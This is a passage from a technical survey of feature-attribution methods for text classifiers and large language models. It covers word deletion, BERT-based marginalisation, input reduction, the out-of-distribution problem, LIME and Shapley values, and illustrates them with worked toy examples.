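| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on such words. But the scale may account for part of the difference, because dividing by S produces very large scores when a model starts out nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.90 scores 104, the same as "masterpiece", the highest-scoring word for the two-way LSTM. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 scores only 0.8. A network that is more confident in its correct answers will tend to have higher scores, even if deleting a word changes its probabilities no more than it changes another network's.

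The negative scores helped find errors. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". A word would get that score if removing it raised the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79. Other harmful words included "skip" in "skip work to see it" and "best" in a sentence that began "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". In each case, the two-way LSTM seems to have given the word its usual sentiment without adjusting it for the rest of the sentence.

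### Two toy models

Removing one feature at a time can give misleading scores even if every measurement is exact, as with the review that contained both "great" and "superb". Two simpler models, each with a two-word input, show that the scores can be too low or too high. The either-word model outputs 1 if at least one of the words is present, and the both-words model outputs 1 only if both are.

| Words present | Either-word model | Both-words model |
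|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When both words are present, each model outputs 1. Deleting either word doesn't change the either-word model's output, so its scores are (0, 0). Deleting either word lowers the both-words model's output to 0, so its scores are (1, 1). The either-word model's scores suggest that its output depends on neither word, although the output would be 0 if both were deleted. The both-words model's scores add up to 2, although its output is only 1.

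Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the first case as an objection to the 2008 method. In their version, a person works out "1 OR 1", and hiding either value leaves the answer unchanged, so both values score zero. They call this an incorrect explanation of how the values contribute to the answer, and argue that an explanation has to consider every subset of the features.

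The interaction between the words accounts for both results. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines an interaction as the effect of adding two features together minus the effects of adding each alone. In the either-word model, each word alone adds 1 and the pair adds 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. In the both-words model, each word alone adds nothing and the pair adds 1, so the interaction is +1, which indicates synergy.

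Deleting a word from the full input removes both the word's own effect and the interaction, so the word's score is the sum of the two. This is 1 − 1 = 0 in the either-word model and 0 + 1 = 1 in the both-words model. The total is too high in the both-words model because each word's score includes the whole interaction. If a model needed five words together, the five scores would add up to 5.

One remedy, used in Oh's *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), is to compare the effect of adding a feature to a background example with the effect of removing it from the full input. In the either-word model, each word has an effect of 1 when added and 0 when removed, which Oh labels "redundant". In the both-words model, each word has an effect of 0 when added and 1 when removed, which Oh labels "amplified". In tests on eight real tabular datasets, 45–57% of the pairs of features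 with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels.

Another remedy is to remove several features together. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes a model's answer. For the either-word model, this set contains both words, so the method detects them despite their redundancy. For the both-words model, it contains only one word, which could be either, so the word left out is no less important than the one included. Checking every combination is impossible for a text of ordinary length. The hotel reviews in their experiment averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has about 10³⁶ possible subsets. They instead trained a second network to choose the deletions, rewarding it more for changing the answer with fewer deletions. It tended to pick phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel, such as the rooms or the service, but the sets it found were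 not guaranteed to be the smallest.

Some researchers think redundant evidence should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score a passage in a prompt by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, and argue that repeating an instruction should not make it look more important. This is reasonable for deciding which passages could be cut, but it does not fit their own example of a traveller who hears the same directions from two people. They say the explanation should mainly credit the first person, yet if the directions are exact duplicates, both people score zero.

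### Removal in large language models

For large language models, the removed features are often whole sentences or passages. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) score each one by how much removing it lowers the log probability of the model's original response. This requires one run of the model for each sentence or passage, plus one for the full prompt. For a long prompt, this can take far more compute than generating the response did.

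Liu and colleagues used three shortcuts to make the calculation over 300 times faster in some settings. They store and reuse computations for the text before the removed passage, and they estimate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. They also remove whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered most. This last shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. The toy models violate this assumption, since removing both words lowers the output by 1 in each model, while the single removals add up to 0 in one model and 2 in the other. On a set of questions with supporting documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the paragraph effects and the summed sentence effects. Strong interactions within paragraphs were therefore probably uncommon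 in that data, though a few paragraphs with repeated facts could violate the assumption without lowering the correlation much.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method gradually suppresses tokens instead of deleting them, and estimates the scores for removing each token alone, all at once, from the changes in the output. For an error of about ε, it needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, or one run per token if that is fewer. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the complicated joint effects of suppressing many tokens are small. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, were consistent with this requirement. But the method estimates the same scores as ordinary deletion, so even a perfect estimate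 would give the either-word model (0, 0).

An experiment with retrieved documents suggests that redundancy is a real problem for these models. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six open models questions along with passages containing the answers, then changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere in the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original date instead of giving the new one had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

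Scores from removing one passage at a time were poor at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Given one random answer of each kind, they would rank the pair correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing a passage has little effect when another passage, or the model's memory, can supply the same answer. In the second case, the model resembles the either-word model with one of the two words stored in its weights, where deleting text can't remove it. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without all the passages worked better, at 79% on average. Abbas and colleagues caution that this comparison measures what information was already in the model's weights, which may differ from what the model used.

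## What counts as a missing word

A researcher who removes a word from a text must either put something in its place or join the remaining text. The table shows the main options, using the review "It's a masterpiece" as an example.

| What happens to "masterpiece" | What the model receives | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's a." | What is the output for the shorter text? |
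| Zeros replace its embedding | "It's a" and a vector that belongs to no word | What is the output with a blank vector there? |
| A padding, unknown-word or mask token replaces it | "It's a" and a marker | What is the output with this marker there? |
| Words drawn by overall frequency replace it | "It's a of", "It's a film" | What is the average output with an arbitrary word there? |
| Words predicted from the context replace it | "It's a classic", "It's a failure" | What is the average output with a word that fits there? |

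*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review lowers the probability of "positive", so every word seems to matter. Deleting words from a negative review changes nothing, so no word seems to matter. In both cases the scores reflect how the model handles broken grammar. Deletion can also leave a natural sentence with a different meaning, as when "The film was not good" loses its "not".

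### Averaging over possible words

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered three ways to make a feature unknown, as Zintgraf and colleagues recount. One can label it as unknown, which few classifiers allow, retrain the classifier without it, or average the output over the values it might have had. The averaging is called marginalisation:

p(c | x without i) = Σ_w p(w | x without i) · p(c | x with w at position i)

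For text, w runs over the vocabulary. The first factor is the probability of word w given the rest of the text, and the second is the classifier's output with w in the gap. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko approximated the first factor by the overall frequency of each value, as if features were independent. Zintgraf and colleagues called this very crude for images because a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours, so they sampled patches to fit their surroundings. In a photograph of a saxophone, the cruder method gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

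Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the idea to text with the help of BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Their algorithm scores one token as follows:

1. Mask the token and use BERT to calculate the probability of every vocabulary item at that position.
2. Discard candidates with a probability below 0.00001.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
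4. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighted by BERT's, and rescale to allow for the discarded candidates.
5. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds of the original prediction, which gives the weight of evidence.

The second step keeps an average of 791 of the 30,522 candidates, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. The odds drop from about 47 to 8, so the comma scores 2.5 bits, which is high for a punctuation mark that hardly matters. BERT's alternatives to the comma include "a", with a probability of 0.009, and "not", with 0.002. The classifier's output is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not".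 If we assume the comma has all the remaining probability, the weighted average is 0.978 and the comma's score falls to 0.07 bits.

To compare methods, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each review, one at a time, with words sampled from BERT and plotted the classifier's probability. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Over 700 sentences, the area was 0.497 for marginalisation, 0.517 for replacement with an unknown-word token and 0.528 for "zero erasure", which in their set-up meant inserting the padding token. Words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with zero erasure.

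Neither result shows which method is more faithful. Low scores for neutral words make an explanation more plausible, but a classifier may rely on words that people consider neutral. The curve test uses BERT to replace words, as the method does. When Pham, Bui and colleagues deleted the words instead in *Double Trouble* (2021), the plain deletion method had the smaller area under the curve, 0.424 against 0.473.

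Harbecke and Alt had proposed the same kind of averaging earlier in 2020. Its scores correlated only moderately with those from deletion: 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammar. In one of their examples, the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" gets a high score from averaging but not from deletion. BERT's replacements for it included "warm" and "beautiful", which brought the probability of "negative" below 0.001, and "old" and "cold", which left it near 1.

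Ungrammatical input explains little of this difference, because the shortened review is good English apart from a stray comma. Deletion shows that the review would still be negative without "forced", since "condescending" remains, whereas averaging shows that it might not be if another adjective replaced "forced".

### Predictable words get little credit

Conditional sampling has a price. As Zintgraf and colleagues note, a feature must now meet two conditions to get a high score: it must matter to the prediction, and it must be hard to predict from the features around it. The reason is that the average includes the original word. If BERT gives the original word a probability q, the fall in the classifier's probability is

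(1 − q) × (original output − average output with other words)

and so can never be more than 1 − q.

Pham and colleagues describe a classifier that compares "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing" and labels the pair a contradiction. BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628. Even if the classifier relied entirely on "balloons", averaging could lower its output by no more than 0.037. On the log-odds scale, the drop can still be large when the classifier is nearly certain, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.962 is 5.3 bits. In practice the three words scored close to zero, even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

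Such words are common. In the three datasets that Pham and colleagues used, BERT's first guess was exactly the original word 49% to 65% of the time.

The scores also depend on the model that fills the gap. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and recalculated the scores for the same classifier. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard this as an improvement, because neither word expresses an opinion. But training on film reviews should make these words easier for BERT to predict, which would lower their scores even if the classifier relied on them.

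A left-to-right language model can itself fill gaps in its input, although it predicts each word only from the earlier text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses Bayes' rule to account for the later text as well. Suppose the gap in "hot … balloons" has two candidates, "air" with a probability of 0.2 after "hot" and "water" with 0.8. If "balloons" has a probability of 0.3 after "hot air" and 0.001 after "hot water", multiplying the probabilities gives 0.06 for "air" and 0.0008 for "water". The probability of "air" given both neighbours is therefore 0.06/0.0608, or about 99%. In tests on eight small models, prompt tokens with attribution scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, except in two older models.

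Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score near zero correctly reflects how little information a predictable word adds to the rest of the text, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest. To find shorter inputs, they also tried deleting other words of low importance at each step. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones the model needs.

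One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Reduced inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words across the three tasks. People could seldom answer the reduced questions about paragraphs, and their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 to 32. They showed little preference on most tasks when asked to choose between a reduced input and one with the same number of words removed at random.

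Another paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos". Without it the question could be about either team, but the model still gave the Broncos' location. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the importance score, which correctly shows that the answer did not depend on the name.

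However, the model may still have used the name when it was there. In the keyword program, "great" also scored zero, because Positive was the default. We learn even less from the one-word question about how the model handled the original. Questions like "did" are unlike anything in its training data, and it was never trained to give low-confidence answers to them.

Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models to spread probability evenly over the possible answers to reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and reduced questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0.

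### Training the model on inputs with gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a more precise argument against out-of-distribution inputs. They point out that with a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what caused its confidence to fall. But people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, and the output for an unfamiliar input depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from.

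They imagine a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. If the baseline is a mask token that never appeared in training, each word's score is the classifier's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every real word but give the mask token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. A word that both classifiers rate at 0.95 scores 0.45 with the first and 0.05 with the second.

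To fix this, they add a copy of each training example with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens missing. The classifier then learns how likely each label is given only the words that remain. Feng and colleagues' training instead rewards uncertainty about a reduced input, even if its remaining words are a real clue to the label.

Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers lost when 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens were missing. For ordinary classifiers, the smallest losses came from using a mask token or from attention masking, which stops the rest of the network from using a token. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs are out-of-distribution, but this may be unfair to marginalisation, which can replace "great" with "terrible" in a positive review. A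 classifier that then changes its answer is right about the new text.

Classifiers trained on inputs with gaps kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. Their accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points.

The main objection to retraining is that it explains a different model. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a model for which these inputs were in-distribution would be a different one. The change can be large. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, they used random search to look for the words whose removal lowered confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary classifiers and 32 points in retrained ones. The remedy therefore suits developers who can train a model this way before releasing it. Someone auditing a model already in use would learn about a retrained version instead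 of the model itself.

The problem may also be smaller when only one word is missing. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26.

### Gaps in the prompts of large language models

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain answers when parts of the input are missing. In one brain scan, blacking out regions away from a tumour changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They propose correcting the model's output rather than retraining the model, because large language models are expensive to retrain and outsiders usually can't retrain them at all.

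Their correction multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They choose the matrix and constants so that the corrected outputs for inputs with gaps are as close as possible to the model's answers to the complete inputs. For example, if gaps always raise the logit of "healthy" by 1, the correction can subtract 1. On eight medical datasets, including two sets of exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Changing the replacement gave inconsistent results.

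Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted answers shift. But some shift is reasonable, since even an ideal classifier would always choose the most common answer if it had no input. Some of the shift that the correction removes may therefore be a legitimate response to missing evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token is a neutral replacement for a word in a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also uses a mask token, but for a diffusion language model, which learns to treat the mask as "no information" because it fills in masked tokens throughout training. It points out that left-to-right models have no such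 trained baseline. The claim that a mask token is neutral for those models therefore needs evidence.

Deleting a single token can also change a value instead of removing it. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions from table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50" becoming "Age: 0", and therefore removes the whole field, name and value together.

Replacing a letter can also change how the rest of the text divides into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines this in DNA language models, where researchers replace letters of the sequence with N, for "unknown". DNABERT-2 groups several letters into one token, but the Ns break up these groups. Replacing 20 to 50 letters multiplies the number of tokens by 1.28 to 1.67. The measured effect then reflects both the lost evidence and the changed tokens. HyenaDNA doesn't have this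 problem because it reads one letter per token.

Attention masking leaves the tokens and their positions unchanged, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it. The mask has to be in place while the model processes the prompt, or the representations of later tokens may already contain information from the hidden one. Masking also requires access to the model's internals.

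Users of a commercial model can only edit the prompt. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as a particular person whose attributes were listed in the prompt. They removed three attributes, either by deleting them or by marking them "not recorded". Almost the same proportion of answers changed with each method, 53% with one and 54% with the other. But about 30% of answers changed when they ran an identical prompt twice, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that a missing attribute mattered.

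## Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME and Shapley values

Removing one word at a time misses redundant evidence, and testing every combination of words takes far too many runs for a text of ordinary length. LIME and SHAP compromise by running the model on versions of the input with some combinations of features missing. They then fit a simple formula, called the surrogate model, that predicts the output from the remaining features. The formula's weights serve as the attribution scores.

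### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs. The classifier may work with embeddings or other numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the surrogate receives only a list z′ with an entry for each distinct word in the text, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out the missing ones.

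To explain a prediction for a text x, LIME follows these steps:

1. Choose at random how many words to remove, then which ones, and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Run the model on the shortened text z and record the probability f(z) of the class in question. Repeat from the first step, typically thousands of times.
3. Give each shortened text a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the text is to the original.
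4. Select K words to appear in the explanation.
5. Find the formula g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_K z′_K that best predicts the recorded probabilities, with errors on heavily weighted texts counting most.

The weights in step 3 come from the proximity kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. The last two steps are an approximate way to minimise

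L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the weighted squared loss, which measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near x. Ω, the complexity penalty, is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, because a reader can't make sense of hundreds of scores. Checking every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. It then fits the weights of the selected words by least squares.

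In the standard LIME software for text, the weight of a shortened text depends only on the share of distinct words removed (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). At the default kernel width, the weight is 0.87 when a quarter of them are removed, 0.50 when half are, 0.14 when three quarters are and 0.0003 when all are.

The review that contained both "great" and "superb" shows what these weights do. If we ignore its other words, it has four versions:

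| Words present | Probability of "positive" | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 1 |
| "Great" only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Superb" only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

If all four versions had equal weight, the best formula would be 0.595 plus 0.21 for each word present. With the default weights, the version with neither word hardly counts, so the formula becomes 0.88 plus 0.02 for each word present. Deleting one word at a time also gives each word a score of 0.02. A narrow kernel therefore measures a word's effect when most other words are present, while a wide one also includes its effect when most are missing.

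### Newsgroup headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to check. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each classifier to at most ten words of any review. LIME, also limited to ten words, found over 90% of the words the classifiers used. A competing method that removed words one after another did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on a tree's output.

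This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in small models. But recall only measures which words appear in the explanation, not whether their scores are right or whether a reader could tell how the words work together.

The next experiments used posts from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. A classifier told them apart with 94.0% accuracy on test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both classifiers outside the newsgroups.

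| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher accuracy on the usual test data. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore showed online workers six-word explanations from both classifiers for six posts and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the better one, and did better still when an algorithm chose posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible. Explanations from the one-after-another method also worked well, though not as well as LIME's, so much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

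In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the researchers retrained the worse classifier without those words. Three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, made it much more accurate on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, one labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, and one labelled a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted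 the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students were also looking at the photographs for the second time, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations. The only classifier in the study was a bad one, so we also don't know whether the explanations would have made students distrust a good one.

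### What the scores converge to

LIME draws its shortened texts at random, so its scores vary from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what they would be with unlimited samples, leaving aside the selection of K words. The scores then settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the kernel width. For a long text with d distinct words and a very wide kernel, the score of word j is roughly proportional to

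E[f | word j present] − (1/d) · Σ_{k≠j} E[f | word k present]

where E means the average over LIME's shortened texts. In other words, a word gets a high score if the model's average output is higher when that word has survived than when some other word has.

The limiting scores are also linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of the outputs of two simpler models, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two. This lets us calculate scores for models built from simple parts.

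One example is a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing each word as 1 or 0, the output is

food + about × everything − food × about × everything

With a very wide kernel and a long review, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give a word a score of about 1 if it stands alone, 0.5 if it is one of two words multiplied together, and 0.3 if it is one of three. So "food" scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The remaining words score close to zero. If the review contains all three words, LIME does considerably better than the one-at-a-time method, which would score all three zero because removing any one of them leaves the output at 1.

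The theory also describes the software well at its default settings. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. As predicted, the three words in the rule received high scores and the others stayed near zero. For a linear classifier, LIME's score for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the classifier and the number that represents the word in the original text. Apart from the constant factor, this is the same kind of breakdown as the products in the film-review classifier.

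### Kernel width and repeated runs

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, and the choice can reverse an explanation. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, including at the default of 0.25. A text with half its words missing has a weight of 0.014 at a width of 0.1, compared with 0.50 at the default, so the two scores describe the word's effect in different sets of texts and can both be correct. But a reader who sees "came" highlighted as evidence for a class can't tell that another width would have marked it as evidence against that class.

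Narrow kernels also make the scores harder to estimate, because few of the random texts have much weight. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores will be within ε of their limiting values, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if the number of samples is at least of the order of

M² · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

where M is an upper limit on the size of the model's output and ν is the kernel width. (A second condition matters less at the default width.) With ν = 0.25, the exponential factor is e^160, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. The software takes 5,000 samples by default, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an explanation that anyone will ever see. It gives a number of samples that is sufficient, however, and not the number that is needed. The 100 runs on the restaurant review agreed well with the theory, so in that case 5,000 samples were evidently enough.

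Repeated runs of LIME on the same input do not always select the same features. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded which features it selected. For one newsgroup post about cryptography or electronics, every run selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about atheism and Christianity, different runs could select different words. The selection step, which the theory leaves out, may add to the instability, because a small change in two scores can decide which word is selected. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite this instability.

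Zhang and colleagues also built artificial data with eight features, using a decision tree to divide the data into six regions. Only three features determined the label in each region, and these differed between regions. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain single predictions. LIME often selected the features that separated the regions instead of those that mattered within the region. For one prediction, sampling ten times closer to the input identified the right features. This supports using a narrower neighbourhood to learn what matters near one input, but with real data nobody knows beforehand how large the regions are.

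Their third concern is less clearly a fault of LIME. For a second post about cryptography or electronics, the words LIME selected had little to do with either subject, so Zhang and colleagues doubt how far one explanation can establish the model's credibility. But the classifier may have relied on those words, as the other newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". Without an independent check, we can't tell whether an odd-looking explanation reflects a problem with the model or with the explanation itself.

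### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid having to choose a kernel width. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a prediction, the average of feature i's effects over all orders of adding the features is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that does not contain i, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

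*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the example of a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so each has a prediction difference of −3. If we instead start with no symptoms and add them one at a time, the first adds 5 and the second subtracts 3. Each symptom comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

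Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one score for each feature present, and show that only Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output. In the example, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, whereas the two prediction differences add up to −6.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the original input scores zero.
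- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that adding a feature has at least as large an effect as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall.

LIME's explanations have the same form, so with its usual settings it must violate local accuracy or consistency. An equal-weight LIME fit to the sickness score also gives each symptom a score of 1, but its constant term is 2, so it predicts 4 for a patient with both symptoms, whose actual score is 2.

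Lundberg and Lee also found that a regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if its settings change. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the penalty for complexity and weights each combination by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, a combination with one or nine of them present has a weight of 0.1, while one with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours inputs with few words missing, but this one gives equal weight to inputs with only a few words left. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the formula to match the model exactly in both cases.

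For the sickness score, matching the output with no symptoms sets the starting value to 0, and matching the output with both symptoms requires the two symptoms' scores to add up to 2. Within that limit, the regression brings each score as close as possible to 5, the output for one symptom alone. The best fit gives each symptom a score of 1, which is its Shapley value.

An exact calculation still needs all 2^M combinations, so Kernel SHAP samples them for longer inputs. In tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier sampling method to reach a similar accuracy. Shapley values also require a choice of what f(S) should be when features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output given the features in S. This average is hard to compute, so in practice they often treat the features as independent, which can produce the same unnatural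 inputs as other forms of removal.

To support their choice of properties, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in simple cases. Thirty people explained the sickness score, and 52 divided a $5 prize among three men with results of 5, 4 and 0, where the prize equalled the best result. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This shows that Shapley values match common ideas about sharing credit when people already know the rule, but not that people could work out the rule from the values alone. For example, few people told that fever and cough are each credited with 1 would guess that a fever without a cough gives a sickness score of 5.

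### Two rules with the same scores

The either-word and both-words models make this problem more precise. LIME, with equal weight on all four combinations of their two words, fits them as follows:

| Words present | Either-word model | LIME's fit | Both-words model | LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

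In both fits, each word adds 1/2. The constant terms differ (1/4 and −1/4), but highlighted text doesn't show them. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear near the input, and proposed telling users how well the surrogate fits. Here, that would show users that the fit is imperfect, but not which rule the model follows, because every error is 0.25 in size for both models.

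Shapley values can't distinguish the two models either. In the either-word model, the first word added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the both-words model, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores 1/2 in both models, and the starting value is 0 in both, so the explanations are identical. But deleting one word leaves the either-word model's output unchanged and reduces the both-words model's output to 0, so even exact Shapley values don't determine the effect of deleting a single word.

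A narrower LIME kernel does give the two models different scores. If the two words occur in a long text and both models ignore the rest of it, each word's score follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas. The either-word model's output equals the sum of the two word indicators minus their product, so each word's score under that model is 1 minus its score under the both-words model.

| Method | Either-word model | Both-words model |
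|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, kernel width 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LIME, default width of 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
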